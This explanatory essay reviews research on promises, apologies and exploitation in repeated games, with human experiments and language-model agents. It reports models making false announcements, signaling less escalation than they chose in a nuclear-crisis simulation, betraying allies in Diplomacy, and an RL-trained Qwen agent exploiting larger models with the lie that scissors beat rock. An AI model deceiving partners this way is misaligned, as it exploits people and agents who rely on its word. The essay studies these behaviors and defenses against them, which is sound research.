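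Their announcements changed even though their orders didn't. According to Shi and colleagues, about 90% of announcements in the first round were false promises to order the cheap dish, but by the fourth round both models were openly announcing the expensive one. Trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0. But the appendix reports that when one Claude agent announced first among four GPT agents, Claude broke 44% of its announcements over the whole game and the GPT agents broke 66% of theirs, far too many for agents that had become honest by the fourth round. In either account, a higher trust score meant that an agent expected the others to defect as they had announced.

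Distrust may not have been the main obstacle. An agent certain that the others would order cheap would still have earned 6.8 by ordering expensive, compared with 3 by joining them. With T=6.8, R=3 and P=2, a promise is self-committing only if the chance of another round is at least 3.8/4.8, or 79%, even if all five players would punish a breach forever. The printed prompts give neither the number of rounds nor the chance of another one. An agent that treated each round as the last would order expensive, however much it trusted the others.

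Ignoring promises thus protected GPT and Claude from the losses that Llama suffered, but reduced their earnings by one point per round. The agents at the all-Llama tables gave each other the worst possible references but still earned almost the full 3 points.

### Honest until the stakes rise

A partner can also build credibility when little is at stake and exploit it when a lie is worth more. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a leader publicly signaled its next step on a ladder from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and privately chose the step it would actually take. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns.

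At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Once a crisis turned nuclear, Claude went further than it had announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. In one case it signaled nuclear posturing (175 on Payne's ladder) but chose a strategic nuclear threat (850). Its opponents still rated it highly credible 51% of the time and not credible only 8% of the time. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline, but only two of six with one.

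Payne concludes that Claude was building trust deliberately. Claude may instead have been honest at low stakes because it had nothing to gain by lying, and the private reasoning he quotes is about lost territory rather than reputation. Either way, an agent that judges a partner by its average record will overrate the partner's honesty if most of that record comes from turns when lying wasn't worthwhile. The earlier calculation of how quickly a cooperator can identify a liar has the same weakness, because it assumes that the liar lies equally often in every round.

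GPT-5.2 surprised an opponent in another way. In one game against Gemini with a deadline, it acted with restraint for 18 turns, often doing less than it had signaled. Gemini had just cited GPT's "consistent pattern of 'say-do' gaps" and predicted a conventional attack when GPT launched a large nuclear strike on the last turn. GPT kept its word, since it had signaled exactly this strike, which the game's random accident rule then escalated to all-out war. The surprise resembles that of the Diplomacy agent that honored almost every contract until its rivals were too weak to respond. In both cases, the opponents' record of past behavior was accurate but no longer predicted what came next.

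Every game in the simulation ended with a winner and a loser, so it isn't a cooperation dilemma. Payne also didn't run it without signals, so it can't show how much Claude's misleading signals contributed to its wins.

### Free-text Diplomacy

Language models also break promises in Diplomacy, where they negotiate in ordinary sentences instead of contracts that a program can check. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets general-purpose models play the full game without special training. They report that the models still made promises, schemed and betrayed each other. But a betrayal exploits a player only if that player relied on the promise. A player who kept an army in a province loses nothing when a neighbor breaks a promise to leave it alone.

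The same researchers had two models each play France against six copies of a small open-weight model, with and without messages. Without messages, OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on a scale that combines survival, territory and speed of victory. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 built such good relationships that it became reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, talking can hold back a player that is loyal to its allies, even if nobody lies to it. With about 20 games per model, this explanation is only a plausible guess.

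They also tested what kinds of message worked. They told the model playing Turkey, which every other power regarded as an enemy, to improve its relationships using a specified method. Lies and apologies succeeded much more often than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy. The model lied because it was instructed to, and success meant that another power changed its stated view of Turkey. The test doesn't show that any power then made a move Turkey could exploit.

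*SPIN-Bench* (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate 1,864 Diplomacy messages and found that, for every model, more than 98% were consistent with the sender's stated objectives. This is compatible with a high rate of broken promises, because a false promise can serve those objectives. The paper also observed that models often kept to simple patterns of communication after a betrayal instead of changing strategy, which is more worrying for a cooperator. OpenAI's o1 also ended up with less territory when it could negotiate than when it couldn't.

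### People who talk to a machine before playing it

GPT-5.2, which broke 97% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma, behaved very differently with people. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, 234 people each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. The model cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of its games and rarely defected first.

The payoffs partly explain the change. In this game, a promise to cooperate is worth keeping if the chance of another round is above 35%, and the actual chance was 80%. The diner's dilemma required 79% and depended on four other players. GPT also had only one partner to watch here. The prompt was different too, so payoffs and group size may not be the whole explanation.

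Unlike most of the other experiments with unscripted promises, this one included games without messages. In those games, people took advantage of GPT. Cooperation broke down in 64.3% of them, and the person defected first in 99.6% of the breakdowns. When GPT and the person could chat before the first round, cooperation broke down in only 26.8% of games, and the person defected first in 81.5% of those. So people defected first in about 64% of games without messages and 22% of games with a chat before the first round. When they could chat before every round, the figure was about 30%.

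Talk therefore made this conditional cooperator less exposed to exploitation. The opening rounds help explain why. GPT already cooperated in nearly every first round without messages, so a person had little to gain there from a false promise. People cooperated in only 50% to 65% of first rounds without messages, so conversation had a lot of room to change their behavior. A more suspicious agent might have more to lose from talking, because a false promise could persuade it to cooperate when it otherwise wouldn't.

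Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people kept the promises they made to GPT, reporting that speakers honored 94% to 98% of conditional promises to cooperate and carried out 50% of threats to punish. But these figures combine what people said with what GPT said, and they mostly describe how reliable GPT was. Before play, people made a conditional promise in 4.7% of their chats, compared with 45.3% for both speakers together, so GPT made about 95% of those promises. When the two could chat every round, GPT made about 98% of the conditional promises and a similar share of the threats.

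People made plainer commitments, such as saying that they would cooperate, in 39% of their chats before play. They then cooperated in 84% of rounds, which suggests that they usually meant it. But that figure includes people who had promised nothing, so it doesn't measure how often people keep their word to a machine.

Talking may also have made people less wary. When chatting every round with another person, about 40% of participants seemed to play tit-for-tat and 15% to cooperate unconditionally. With GPT, the estimates were 0% and 40%. A dishonest machine could exploit people who cooperate unconditionally, although GPT made no real attempt to. Its good behavior also makes the estimates shaky, because until a partner defects, someone who would retaliate looks the same as someone who wouldn't. Only about 16% of rounds in those games came after any defection.

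## Apologies and claims of accident

When players can defect by accident, an honest apology helps both players, because it lets a cooperator forgive accidents without also forgiving deliberate defections. But if players lose nothing by apologizing, deliberate defectors can apologize as often as honest players do, and an apology then doesn't help the cooperator tell which kind of partner it has.

### What an apology has to cost

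*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) applies the economist Benjamin Ho's theory of apologies to a firm and a disappointed customer. An apology is informative only if good firms apologize more readily than bad ones. That can happen if good firms give up less by apologizing, if they gain more from keeping the customer, or if the two kinds fail in different circumstances. The second condition fits a repeated dilemma best. An honest cooperator expects many rounds of mutual cooperation, whereas a cheat expects its partner to notice the cheating, so the honest player has reason to give up more to apologize.

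Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, worked out how expensive an apology has to be. In their model, a player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b. Two players can agree to cooperate in every round. A player who then defects must either pay the other a penalty δ, which ends the agreement, or apologize by paying a smaller sum γ. If the other player forgives the defection, the agreement continues. Players sometimes defect by mistake, and they tend to copy others who earn more.

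The danger comes from fakers, who join agreements, defect in every round and apologize each time. Against an honest player, a faker earns b−γ per round and the honest player earns γ−c. Two honest players earn b−c each. With b=2 and c=1, as in the paper's main examples, an apology payment γ of 0.5 gives the faker 1.5 and the honest player −0.5, so the faker earns more than the 1 point from honest cooperation. If γ is 1.5, the faker earns only 0.5 and would do better to cooperate.

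Honest players therefore do better than fakers in an evenly mixed population if

(b−c) + (γ−c) > 0 + (b−γ),

which simplifies to γ > c. (The 0 is what two fakers earn from each other.) The threshold is slightly higher if the honest player also bears the cost of proposing the agreement. When apologies cost less than c, fakers take over and there is less cooperation than if players simply retaliated. Apologies worked best when their price was between c and the penalty δ. At much higher prices, retaliation became the more successful strategy again. A free apology is equivalent to forgiving without one.

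The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the compensation γ in any prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects and apologizes in every round earns T−γ instead of R, so γ has to exceed T−R to make this unprofitable. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, T−R is 2 points. A cooperator who receives more than 2 points for each defection can safely accept every apology. It must still retaliate when it receives no compensation, and it needs 3 points to recover its whole loss.

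Agents limited to messages and moves cannot make such a payment directly, but they can give up points through their moves. A player that defects and then cooperates while its partner retaliates earns 5+0 over two rounds, one point less than it would have earned by cooperating in both. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues note that people seem to apologize this way, by cooperating for several rounds after a mistake, but the researchers consider this less clear than an explicit apology.

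### People who say they meant to cooperate

Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested claims of accident that cost nothing to make, with 312 people in Nottingham. In each round, players chose a move, and the computer reversed it with a known probability of one in eight. In half the sessions, players also had to send one of two messages saying which move they had chosen. The partner saw the message next to the move that took effect, so a defection with the message "I chose to cooperate" (the actual labels were neutral) was a claim of accident. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing.

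Cooperation gave the partner twice what it cost the player in one version of the game and 1.5 times in the other.

| | High return | Low return |
|---|---|---|
| First-round cooperation without messages | 47% | 39% |
| First-round cooperation with messages | 60% | 28% |
| Pleas of accident that were true | 24% | 8% |
| Cooperation after a plea of accident | 33% | 14% |
| Cooperation after a plea, if the partner had cooperated and said so the round before | 52% | 31% |
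| Cooperation after two pleas in a row | 16% | 7% |

Messages increased cooperation in the game with high returns to cooperation. In the low-return game, they seemed to reduce it, but that result is statistically weaker. Most claims of accident were lies in both games, and more than 90% of players lied at least once.

People were much more forgiving after these pleas if the partner had a good record, and much less forgiving the second time. The pleas themselves also appear to have increased cooperation. When a partner cooperated in one round and openly admitted defecting in the next, people cooperated 29% of the time in the high-return game and 14% in the low-return game, compared with 52% and 31% after a plea. Players who lied and players who confessed may have differed in other ways, so the messages may not explain the whole gap.

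The safe forgiveness rate in this game is

1 − c/(b × p × (1−2ε)),

where p is the chance of another round and ε is the error rate. It comes to 24% in the high-return game. In the low-return game it is slightly below zero, which means that even tit-for-tat can't quite deter defection. People forgave more than this in both games, so pleading accident should have been profitable for at least some defectors.

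Arechar and colleagues estimated which strategies people were using and simulated 100,000 games between each pair of strategies. The table shows what each kind of player would earn per round against the estimated mix of opponents.

| Strategy | High return | Low return |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects, no messages available | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Always defects and admits it | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Always defects and claims to have cooperated | 1.09 | 0.49 |
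| Cooperative strategies, no messages available | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Cooperative strategies, with messages | 1.13 | 0.16 |

In the games with messages, the two defectors intended the same moves and differed only in what they said, but the one who lied earned about 60% more than the one who confessed. Lying was the most profitable strategy in the low-return game. In the high-return game, cooperative players earned slightly more than liars.

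Compared with silence, messages raised the payoffs of both liars and cooperators, and the difference between them hardly changed, going from 0.31 to 0.33 in the low-return game. These are averages over all opponents, so they don't show how much a liar took from each cooperator they met. The result also depends on how many people lie. Only an estimated 6% of players in the high-return game always defected and claimed to have cooperated, perhaps because people dislike lying or because they never learned that lying would raise their payoffs.

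### Late rides and repeated apologies

The largest experiment on apologies involved 1.5 million Uber customers in the United States. Halperin and colleagues selected customers whose ride had arrived much later than the app predicted, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. An hour after the ride, some received an email with one of three apologies, a $5 coupon, or both. The control group received nothing. The researchers had earlier estimated that a very late ride reduced a customer's later spending by 5% to 10%.

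The apology alone had no detectable effect on spending over the next week, after adjusting for small differences between the groups. By the end of twelve weeks, its effect was slightly negative. A coupon raised spending by about 1.5% in the first week, even after subtracting its cost, and adding a basic apology to the coupon made no difference. The apologies may have had little effect because customers opened only about 30% of the emails.

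A coupon is also a discount, so it might raise spending even if no one reads it as an apology. Uber sent $5 promotions at random times during the same period, and these reduced spending net of discounts by 8.3% among comparable riders. Halperin and colleagues take this as a sign that the timing mattered. However, riders could use the random promotion several times in a week and the apology coupon only once, which could account for much of the difference.

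The researchers randomly chose which customers with a second or third late ride would receive another apology. A first apology with a coupon had raised net spending by about 2%. A second apology did not significantly change spending compared with no apology after the second late ride. A third apology with a coupon reduced spending compared with that of customers who had three late rides but received only two apologies.

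Halperin and colleagues explain this by saying that an apology implies a promise to do better, which makes another failure look worse. People in Nottingham also became much less forgiving after a second plea. But the Uber result doesn't quite fit the theory that cost makes an apology credible, because a third apology had no significant effect without a coupon and backfired with one.

### Language models that apologize

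A model may forgive more readily if it has reason to think a defection was a mistake. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, the normally unforgiving GPT-4 began cooperating again when the experimenters told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. A partner who says the same thing after defecting deserves less trust than the experimenters, who had nothing to gain.

Ufeoshi and colleagues studied how current models apologize to each other. They told two copies of the same model that a round had just ended in a particular way, for example that one had defected and the other had cooperated, though the agents had not played that round. Each agent decided whether to apologize and could write up to 30 words. Both then saw the two decisions and messages and chose their next move.

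The study contains 8,640 of these two-agent records, covering GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 480 of them, the agents knew only the result of the latest round. In another 7,680, the prompt also described an invented earlier round and who had apologized after it. In the last 480, an apologizing agent could offer compensation.

GPT and Gemini apologized almost every time they had defected, whether or not their partner had defected too, and rarely otherwise. Claude was less consistent, and in one version of the game it also apologized after mutual cooperation. Whether it apologized again seemed to depend on whether its partner had apologized too. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologized about 70% of the time if both agents had apologized in the earlier round, but only 23% of the time if only Claude had.

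Mistral apologized almost every time its partner had exploited it. In all 30 cases where no earlier round was given, both agents apologized and then defected.

The most relevant cases are those in which one agent had defected against a cooperator and then apologized.

| Model | Apologizer cooperates next | Wronged partner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
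| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT and Gemini almost always cooperated after apologizing, as an apology implies. In at least 30% of GPT's cases and 53% of Gemini's, the apologizer cooperated while its partner defected. It is sensible for a partner to retaliate once and then return to cooperation, since accepting that loss is how an apologizer without money can compensate its partner. The records stop after one move, so they don't show whether these partners would have returned to cooperation.

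Those two models seldom defected again after apologizing, so they rarely exploited a cooperating partner a second time. Repeat exploitation was probably rare for Claude too. When a Claude agent gave repairing trust as its reason for apologizing and the prompt included an earlier round, about 74% of cases ended in mutual cooperation and 21% in mutual defection. In the remaining 5% or so, one agent defected while the other cooperated, but the defector could have been either agent. However, none of these agents had instructions to exploit anyone, so the low rates are weak evidence of how the same partners would fare against an agent instructed to exploit them.

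### Whether the partners forgave too much

The second column of that table gives the forgiveness rate after an apology, so the earlier limit on safe forgiveness applies to it. The agents were minimizing penalties. A defector received a penalty of 0 and its victim a penalty of 10, and the other penalties varied between three versions of the game.

| Version | Both cooperate | Both defect | Highest safe forgiveness rate |
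|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2 each | 6 each | 2/3 |
| Mild | 2 each | 8 each | 3/4 |
| Harsh | 5 each | 8 each | 0 |

The formula treats each penalty as a negative payoff, so the conventional version has T=0, R=−2, P=−6 and S=−10. Constant defection becomes profitable above (R−P)/(T−P) = 4/6, and alternating between defection and cooperation becomes profitable above 1−(T−R)/(R−S) = 6/8. The lower of these two limits is 2/3. In the mild version, both limits are 3/4.

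The limit on forgiveness in the harsh version is zero because two players who take turns exploiting each other average 5 penalty points per round, the same as if they always cooperated. A partner can alternate against strict tit-for-tat without losing anything, and any forgiveness makes alternating profitable. Some of Claude's messages describe something close to this. One agent that had just exploited its partner wrote that they had "alternated who takes the hit", though it then proposed mutual cooperation.

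The observed forgiveness rates combine all three versions, so they can't be compared directly with each version's limit. Claude's average of about 76% is above the highest limit, so Claude must have exceeded the limit in at least one version. GPT apologized almost every time, so the three versions contributed about equally to its average of 66%. That is above the 47% average of the three limits, so GPT must also have exceeded at least one. Gemini's 46% could just fit within all three limits, but only if its partners almost never forgave in the harsh version. Mistral's 21% could easily fit within all three.

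A partner might therefore profit from defecting and apologizing to Claude or GPT, if the models kept forgiving at this rate. The limits assume a long game in which the agent responds the same way to every defection, but people become much less forgiving when defections are repeated. About 94% of the records behind these rates include an invented earlier round, sometimes with an earlier apology, but the averages combine first and repeated offenses, so the study doesn't show whether the models would keep forgiving.

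### Whether the apologies made a difference

Of the four models, only Claude sometimes apologized and often didn't after exploiting its partner. Its partners cooperated 76% of the time after an apology and 46% without one. If the apologies caused this difference, that would be a serious weakness, because 46% is a safe rate in the conventional and mild versions and 76% is unsafe in both.

But the agents chose whether to apologize, and the two agents in each pair were copies of the same model reading about the same situation. A history that made one Claude agent more likely to apologize could also have made the other more likely to cooperate, even if the apology had no effect. This is quite plausible because Claude responded strongly to who had apologized earlier.

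After mutual defection, Mistral's partners cooperated 50% of the time when it apologized and 76% of the time when it didn't. The apologies may have put its partners off, but it is at least as likely that Mistral apologized more often in situations where both agents were inclined to defect, so such comparisons could be misleading. GPT and Gemini apologized so consistently after defecting that their results offer no useful comparison.

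To test whether apologies cause forgiveness, researchers would have to randomize which partners receive one while keeping the history, payoffs and moves the same. They would also have to pair different models with each other. Mistral defects about half the time after apologizing for exploiting its partner, but Claude learned nothing about Mistral's apologies in these games. Mistral's suspicious partners were also Mistral, so their suspicion shows only how the model treats copies of itself.

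### Paying with penalty points

In the compensation experiment, an apologizing agent could take on some of its partner's penalty. Both agents saw the adjusted scores before their next move. In theory, this deters repeated defection if the points taken on exceed the gain from defecting against a cooperator, which is 2 points in the conventional and mild versions and 5 in the harsh one. The table covers the 30 cases per model in which the apologizer had exploited its partner.

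| Model | Apologies with payment | Average payment | Mutual cooperation after payment | Mutual cooperation after apology alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | – |

Gemini's results are the most encouraging for the theory. Its apologizers cooperated in all 30 cases, whether or not they paid, but their partners defected in 18 of the 22 cases without payment and in none of the 8 with it. One paying agent transferred 5 points, half the partner's penalty, and explained that it was sharing the penalty equally to prove that it wanted to cooperate.

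In Claude's results, by contrast, payment went with less cooperation. Mistral always paid, but its partner cooperated in only one case out of 30. The agents also chose their own payments, and the game ended after the next move, so the points had no further consequences. Ufeoshi and colleagues therefore treat these patterns as associations.

Some of the mismatches between words and actions may come from misunderstanding the game. In the prompts, "Option A" meant defection and "Option B" meant cooperation, but Claude and Mistral sometimes described Option A as the cooperative choice. In the compensation experiment, Mistral apologized in all 30 cases where its partner had just exploited it, said it wanted to rebuild trust, and encouraged both players to choose Option A. It then chose Option A every time, while its partner chose Option B in 21 cases. Although Mistral did what it had announced,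 a partner who heard only the offer to rebuild trust and cooperated would still have received the maximum penalty.

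## Training agents to exploit by talking, and to resist it

The models in the apology experiments were not trained to profit from apologizing, but reinforcement learning can teach an agent to do so even if nobody tells it to deceive. Piche and colleagues trained an exploiter this way, then modified the method to train agents that cooperate and are harder to exploit.

### Ten coins and a hidden hand

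Their game, Trust-and-Split, is the one in which an agent claimed that scissors beat rock. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each privately receives a different hand: rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other, so the players have to talk to find out who values the coins more. Each sends one message, and then both name the number of coins they want at the same time. If the requests add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. A player who asks for a coins when the partner asks for b receives

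10a / max(10, a + b).

Both players see the hands and the requests before the next round, so a lie about a hand soon comes to light.

Suppose Alice has rock and Bob has scissors, and both say so. If Alice asks for ten coins and Bob for none, she earns 100 points and he earns 0. If Bob also asks for ten, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to her and 5 to him. If Bob instead convinces Alice that scissors beat rock, and she asks for none, he gets all ten coins but earns only 10 points, and she earns 0.

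Each player has the winning hand about half the time, which gives these average payoffs per round:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest and leave the coins to the winning hand | 50 | 50 |
| Player 1 always asks for ten, player 2 cooperates | 52.5 | 25 |
| Player 1 also lies successfully whenever it has the losing hand | 55 | 0 |
| Both always ask for ten | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The lies earn a greedy player only 2.5 more points per round, but they reduce the partner's earnings by 25. Even a liar who always succeeds earns only 10% more than an honest cooperator.

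### Greedy agents that tell the truth

Piche and his co-authors first had models learn by playing against themselves. They used a version of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for language models. This version runs several games from the same random starting conditions and compares the agent's score from each turn onward with the average in the other games. The difference is called the advantage, and training makes choices with a positive advantage more likely.

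Small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy. The Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players do, then collapsed. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

The agents probably stayed honest because lying wouldn't have helped them. A partner that asks for ten coins whatever it hears can't be talked into asking for fewer, so training didn't favor false messages over true ones. Someone who checked only whether the messages were true would have rated these agents as perfectly honest.

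### Training against a partner that listens

A learning agent can exploit a partner that acts on what it hears. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to maximize its own reward against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS didn't learn during the experiment and ran at low reasoning effort. Qwen did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps its reward rose while GPT-OSS's fell.

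The false claim about scissors appeared in some of these games. In the conversation that Piche and his co-authors print, GPT-OSS's reasoning covers the arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner is deceiving it. The same lie worked on GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort. Qwen needed about 150 steps to start exploiting GPT-5 nano. The researchers ran that experiment only once because of the cost, though the attack still took only about 56 hours on one H100 chip and $300 in fees for access to the model.

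Both victims surely knew enough to reject the claim, so more reasoning might have protected them. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the exploiter's profit came from lying. With the winning hand, an exploiter does best by telling the truth, since an honest partner will leave it all the coins. With the losing hand, it can simply ask for ten. The researchers don't report how often the exploiter lied, and they didn't run the game without messages.

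### How Advantage Alignment teaches reciprocity

To train agents that resist exploitation, Piche and his co-authors turned to Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. Like LOLA, it allows for the fact that the partner is learning too. LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Advantage Alignment only changes the credit that training gives to each choice. Ordinary GRPO uses the agent's own advantage at turn t, written A₁(t). The new method uses

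A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over all earlier turns k.

A₂(t) is the partner's advantage at turn t, which is positive if the partner did better than in the comparison games. The sum measures how well the agent has been doing, with recent turns counting for more because γ is slightly below 1. β scales the whole extra term.

The extra term is positive when its two main factors have the same sign. Training therefore encourages an agent to help its partner after things have gone well for the agent and hurt its partner after they have gone badly. Suppose there was one earlier turn, and defecting now has an advantage of 0.2 for the agent and −1 for the partner, while cooperating has an advantage of −0.2 for the agent and 1 for the partner. With the values used for Trust-and-Split, β=2 and γ=0.96, the credits are as follows.

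| Agent's advantage in the earlier turn | Credit for cooperating | Credit for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.64 | −1.64 |
| −1 | −2.04 | 2.04 |

This amounts to tit-for-tat. With β=0, defecting would get more credit in both rows.

If β is too small, agents stay greedy, but if it is too large, they can raise the extra term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

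Training requires access to both players' rewards, but the finished agent sees only what an ordinary player sees. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies the method to larger groups. Its formula multiplies each of the other players' advantages by the same measure of the agent's past, then adds up the results. That measure doesn't record who caused a bad result, so the formula alone gives an agent no reason to single out the culprit. This could be a problem in a commons, where retaliation already tends to hurt innocent players.

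### How the trained agents fared

Piche and his co-authors compared three kinds of agent, all based on Qwen-2.5-7B. They trained the defectors on each agent's own reward, the cooperators on the sum of both players' rewards, and the aligned agents with Advantage Alignment. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Agent | Partner | Agent earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
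| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Defector | Defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Aligned | Aligned | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Aligned | Defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Aligned | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The cooperators did worse against defectors than greed alone can explain. A player who asks for ten coins whenever it has the winning hand earns at least 25 points per round on average, whatever its partner does. The cooperators earned 17.5, so they must sometimes have asked for fewer than ten coins when they had the winning hand. They almost never made that mistake with each other. The defectors may have lied, but the cooperators may also have misread honest messages, since their only partners while learning to talk were other cooperators.

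Without talking, a cooperator wouldn't know whose hand wins and might ask for five coins. By a rough calculation, it would then earn 18.3 points per round against a defector, which would earn 36.7. Talking therefore left cooperators about as badly off against defectors as silence would have, and it raised the defectors' earnings by about 14 points. But two cooperators earned more by talking, 49.9 points each compared with the 27.5 they would have earned by splitting the coins equally in silence.

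The aligned agents lost much less. An agent that cooperated in the first round and then asked for ten coins in each of the other nine would average 27.25 against a defector's 30.0, which is very close to the actual result. The aligned agents also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators.

These averages cover eight training runs, or seeds, which differed only in their random starting points. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs failed, producing agents that earned what constant defectors earn. If those two averaged 27.5 with copies of themselves, the six successful runs must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. The two failures also make the group look slightly more robust than the six cooperative agents were, because constant defectors are hard to exploit.

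The researchers then repeated their attack, training a new Qwen agent against frozen aligned agents. This time the new agent couldn't gain an advantage over them, and it learned to cooperate.

That is a good result, but exploitation is much easier to deter in this game than in the prisoner's dilemma. With average payoffs of 52.5, 50, 27.5 and 25, Molander's formula gives a safe forgiveness rate of 90% in a long game. Successful lying changes the first and last payoffs to 55 and 0, which lowers the safe rate to 82%. An agent could therefore overlook most greedy requests and still make cooperation the best reply. The attacker was also a 7-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might find better lies.

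### How dependable the training is

Piche and his co-authors removed parts of the method one at a time and trained each reduced version three times. The table shows what agents earned when playing copies of themselves. The middle game is similar to Trust-and-Split, in which the players divide hats, books and balls, know each other's values and can't talk.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Splitting without messages | Trust-and-Split |
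|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No practice against earlier versions of the agent | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No grouping of games with the same starting conditions | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No extra term (β=0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the extra term, agents became greedy in every game. Practice against earlier versions was essential in the silent splitting game but made no clear difference in Trust-and-Split. Grouping games by their starting conditions was essential in Trust-and-Split, probably because the hands affect the payoffs so much. An agent with the losing hand earns little even from a fair partner, and it shouldn't learn to retaliate for that. These results don't show which parts of the training protect an agent from defectors, because the agents played only copies of themselves.

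The training is also fragile. In the failed runs, the agents' language drifted until they often broke the required reply format. With the same settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down after roughly 400 steps, and the model's output became malformed. The researchers hadn't tuned the settings for Olmo, so the method might still work on it.

Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat takes far less compute. In Trust-and-Split, the prompt told the model to be honest about its hand and leave the coins to the player who valued them more, but to lie and ask for ten coins if its partner had lied or defected in the previous round. This kind of instruction worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but failed to produce robust cooperation in either splitting game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model only has to copy its partner's last move. In Trust-and-Split, it first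 has to work out whether that move was a defection, which depends on both hands, the messages and the request. The small model may have lacked the skill to carry out a sound strategy, so other prompts or stronger models could do better.

### Disbelieving lies or punishing greed

The aligned agents clearly punish greed. In one printed game, Alice asks for too many coins in round 7 after Bob has defected, and cooperates in round 9 after he resumes cooperating. There is much less evidence that they disbelieve lies. The defectors they faced were trained in a way that had left agents truthful about their hands. The new attacker was free to lie, and its failure shows that lying didn't help it over a whole game, but not that the aligned agent detected any particular lie.

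Punishment alone could explain that failure. A player with the losing hand gains at most 10 points by lying instead of honestly leaving the coins to its partner. If the partner responds by asking for ten coins in the next round, the liar earns an average of 27.5 points in that round instead of 50. An agent that believed every lie could still deter liars this way. The training formula contains only payoffs, so it does not directly reward an agent for checking whether a message is true.

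Researchers could use the first round to test whether an aligned agent rejects a lie. They would give the agent rock and have its partner claim that scissors beat rock. The partner hasn't made any requests yet, so the agent can't be punishing it for greed. If the agent still asks for ten coins, it has rejected the lie, provided it asks for fewer when a partner truthfully claims the winning hand.

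For later rounds, researchers could script four partners, one for each combination of true or false messages and fair or greedy requests. An agent that only punishes greed would retaliate against both greedy partners but keep cooperating with the one that lied about its hand and made a fair request. An agent that had learned to be skeptical of cheap talk would also give less weight to that partner's next message.

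Researchers could also block the exploiter's messages and see how much of its profit remains. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) did something similar in *Used Car Salesbots?*, where a buyer and a seller exchange price offers and free-text messages. They trained the model Qwen3-8B to earn as much as possible as either the buyer or the seller. They didn't reward it for deceiving, but a judge model rated it less honest after training.

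When the trained buyer knew both sides' price limits, training lowered the price by 22% of the gains from trade. Without messages, the reduction was only 1%, so the buyer's advantage depended almost entirely on talk. The trained seller still got higher prices without messages, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that it relied on aggressive offers. But removing messages cut the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal from 63% to 2.5%. A seller earns nothing without a deal, so its income also depended heavily on messages. Each bargain was a one-off, so the other player couldn't punish a lie in a later one.

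### Training listeners what to believe

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models directly on when to change their answers. Pairs of language models discussed trivia questions, and at each turn the models wrote several alternative replies, so every conversation branched. A reply's score was the number of replies that contained the correct answer, counting itself and all the replies that followed from it. Training then favored higher-scoring replies over lower-scoring alternatives. The researchers used equal numbers of cases in which a model should keep its answer and cases in which it should accept a correction.

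The balance was essential. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B gave the right answer when its partner challenged a correct answer or corrected a wrong one.

| Training | Partner challenges a correct answer | Partner corrects a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

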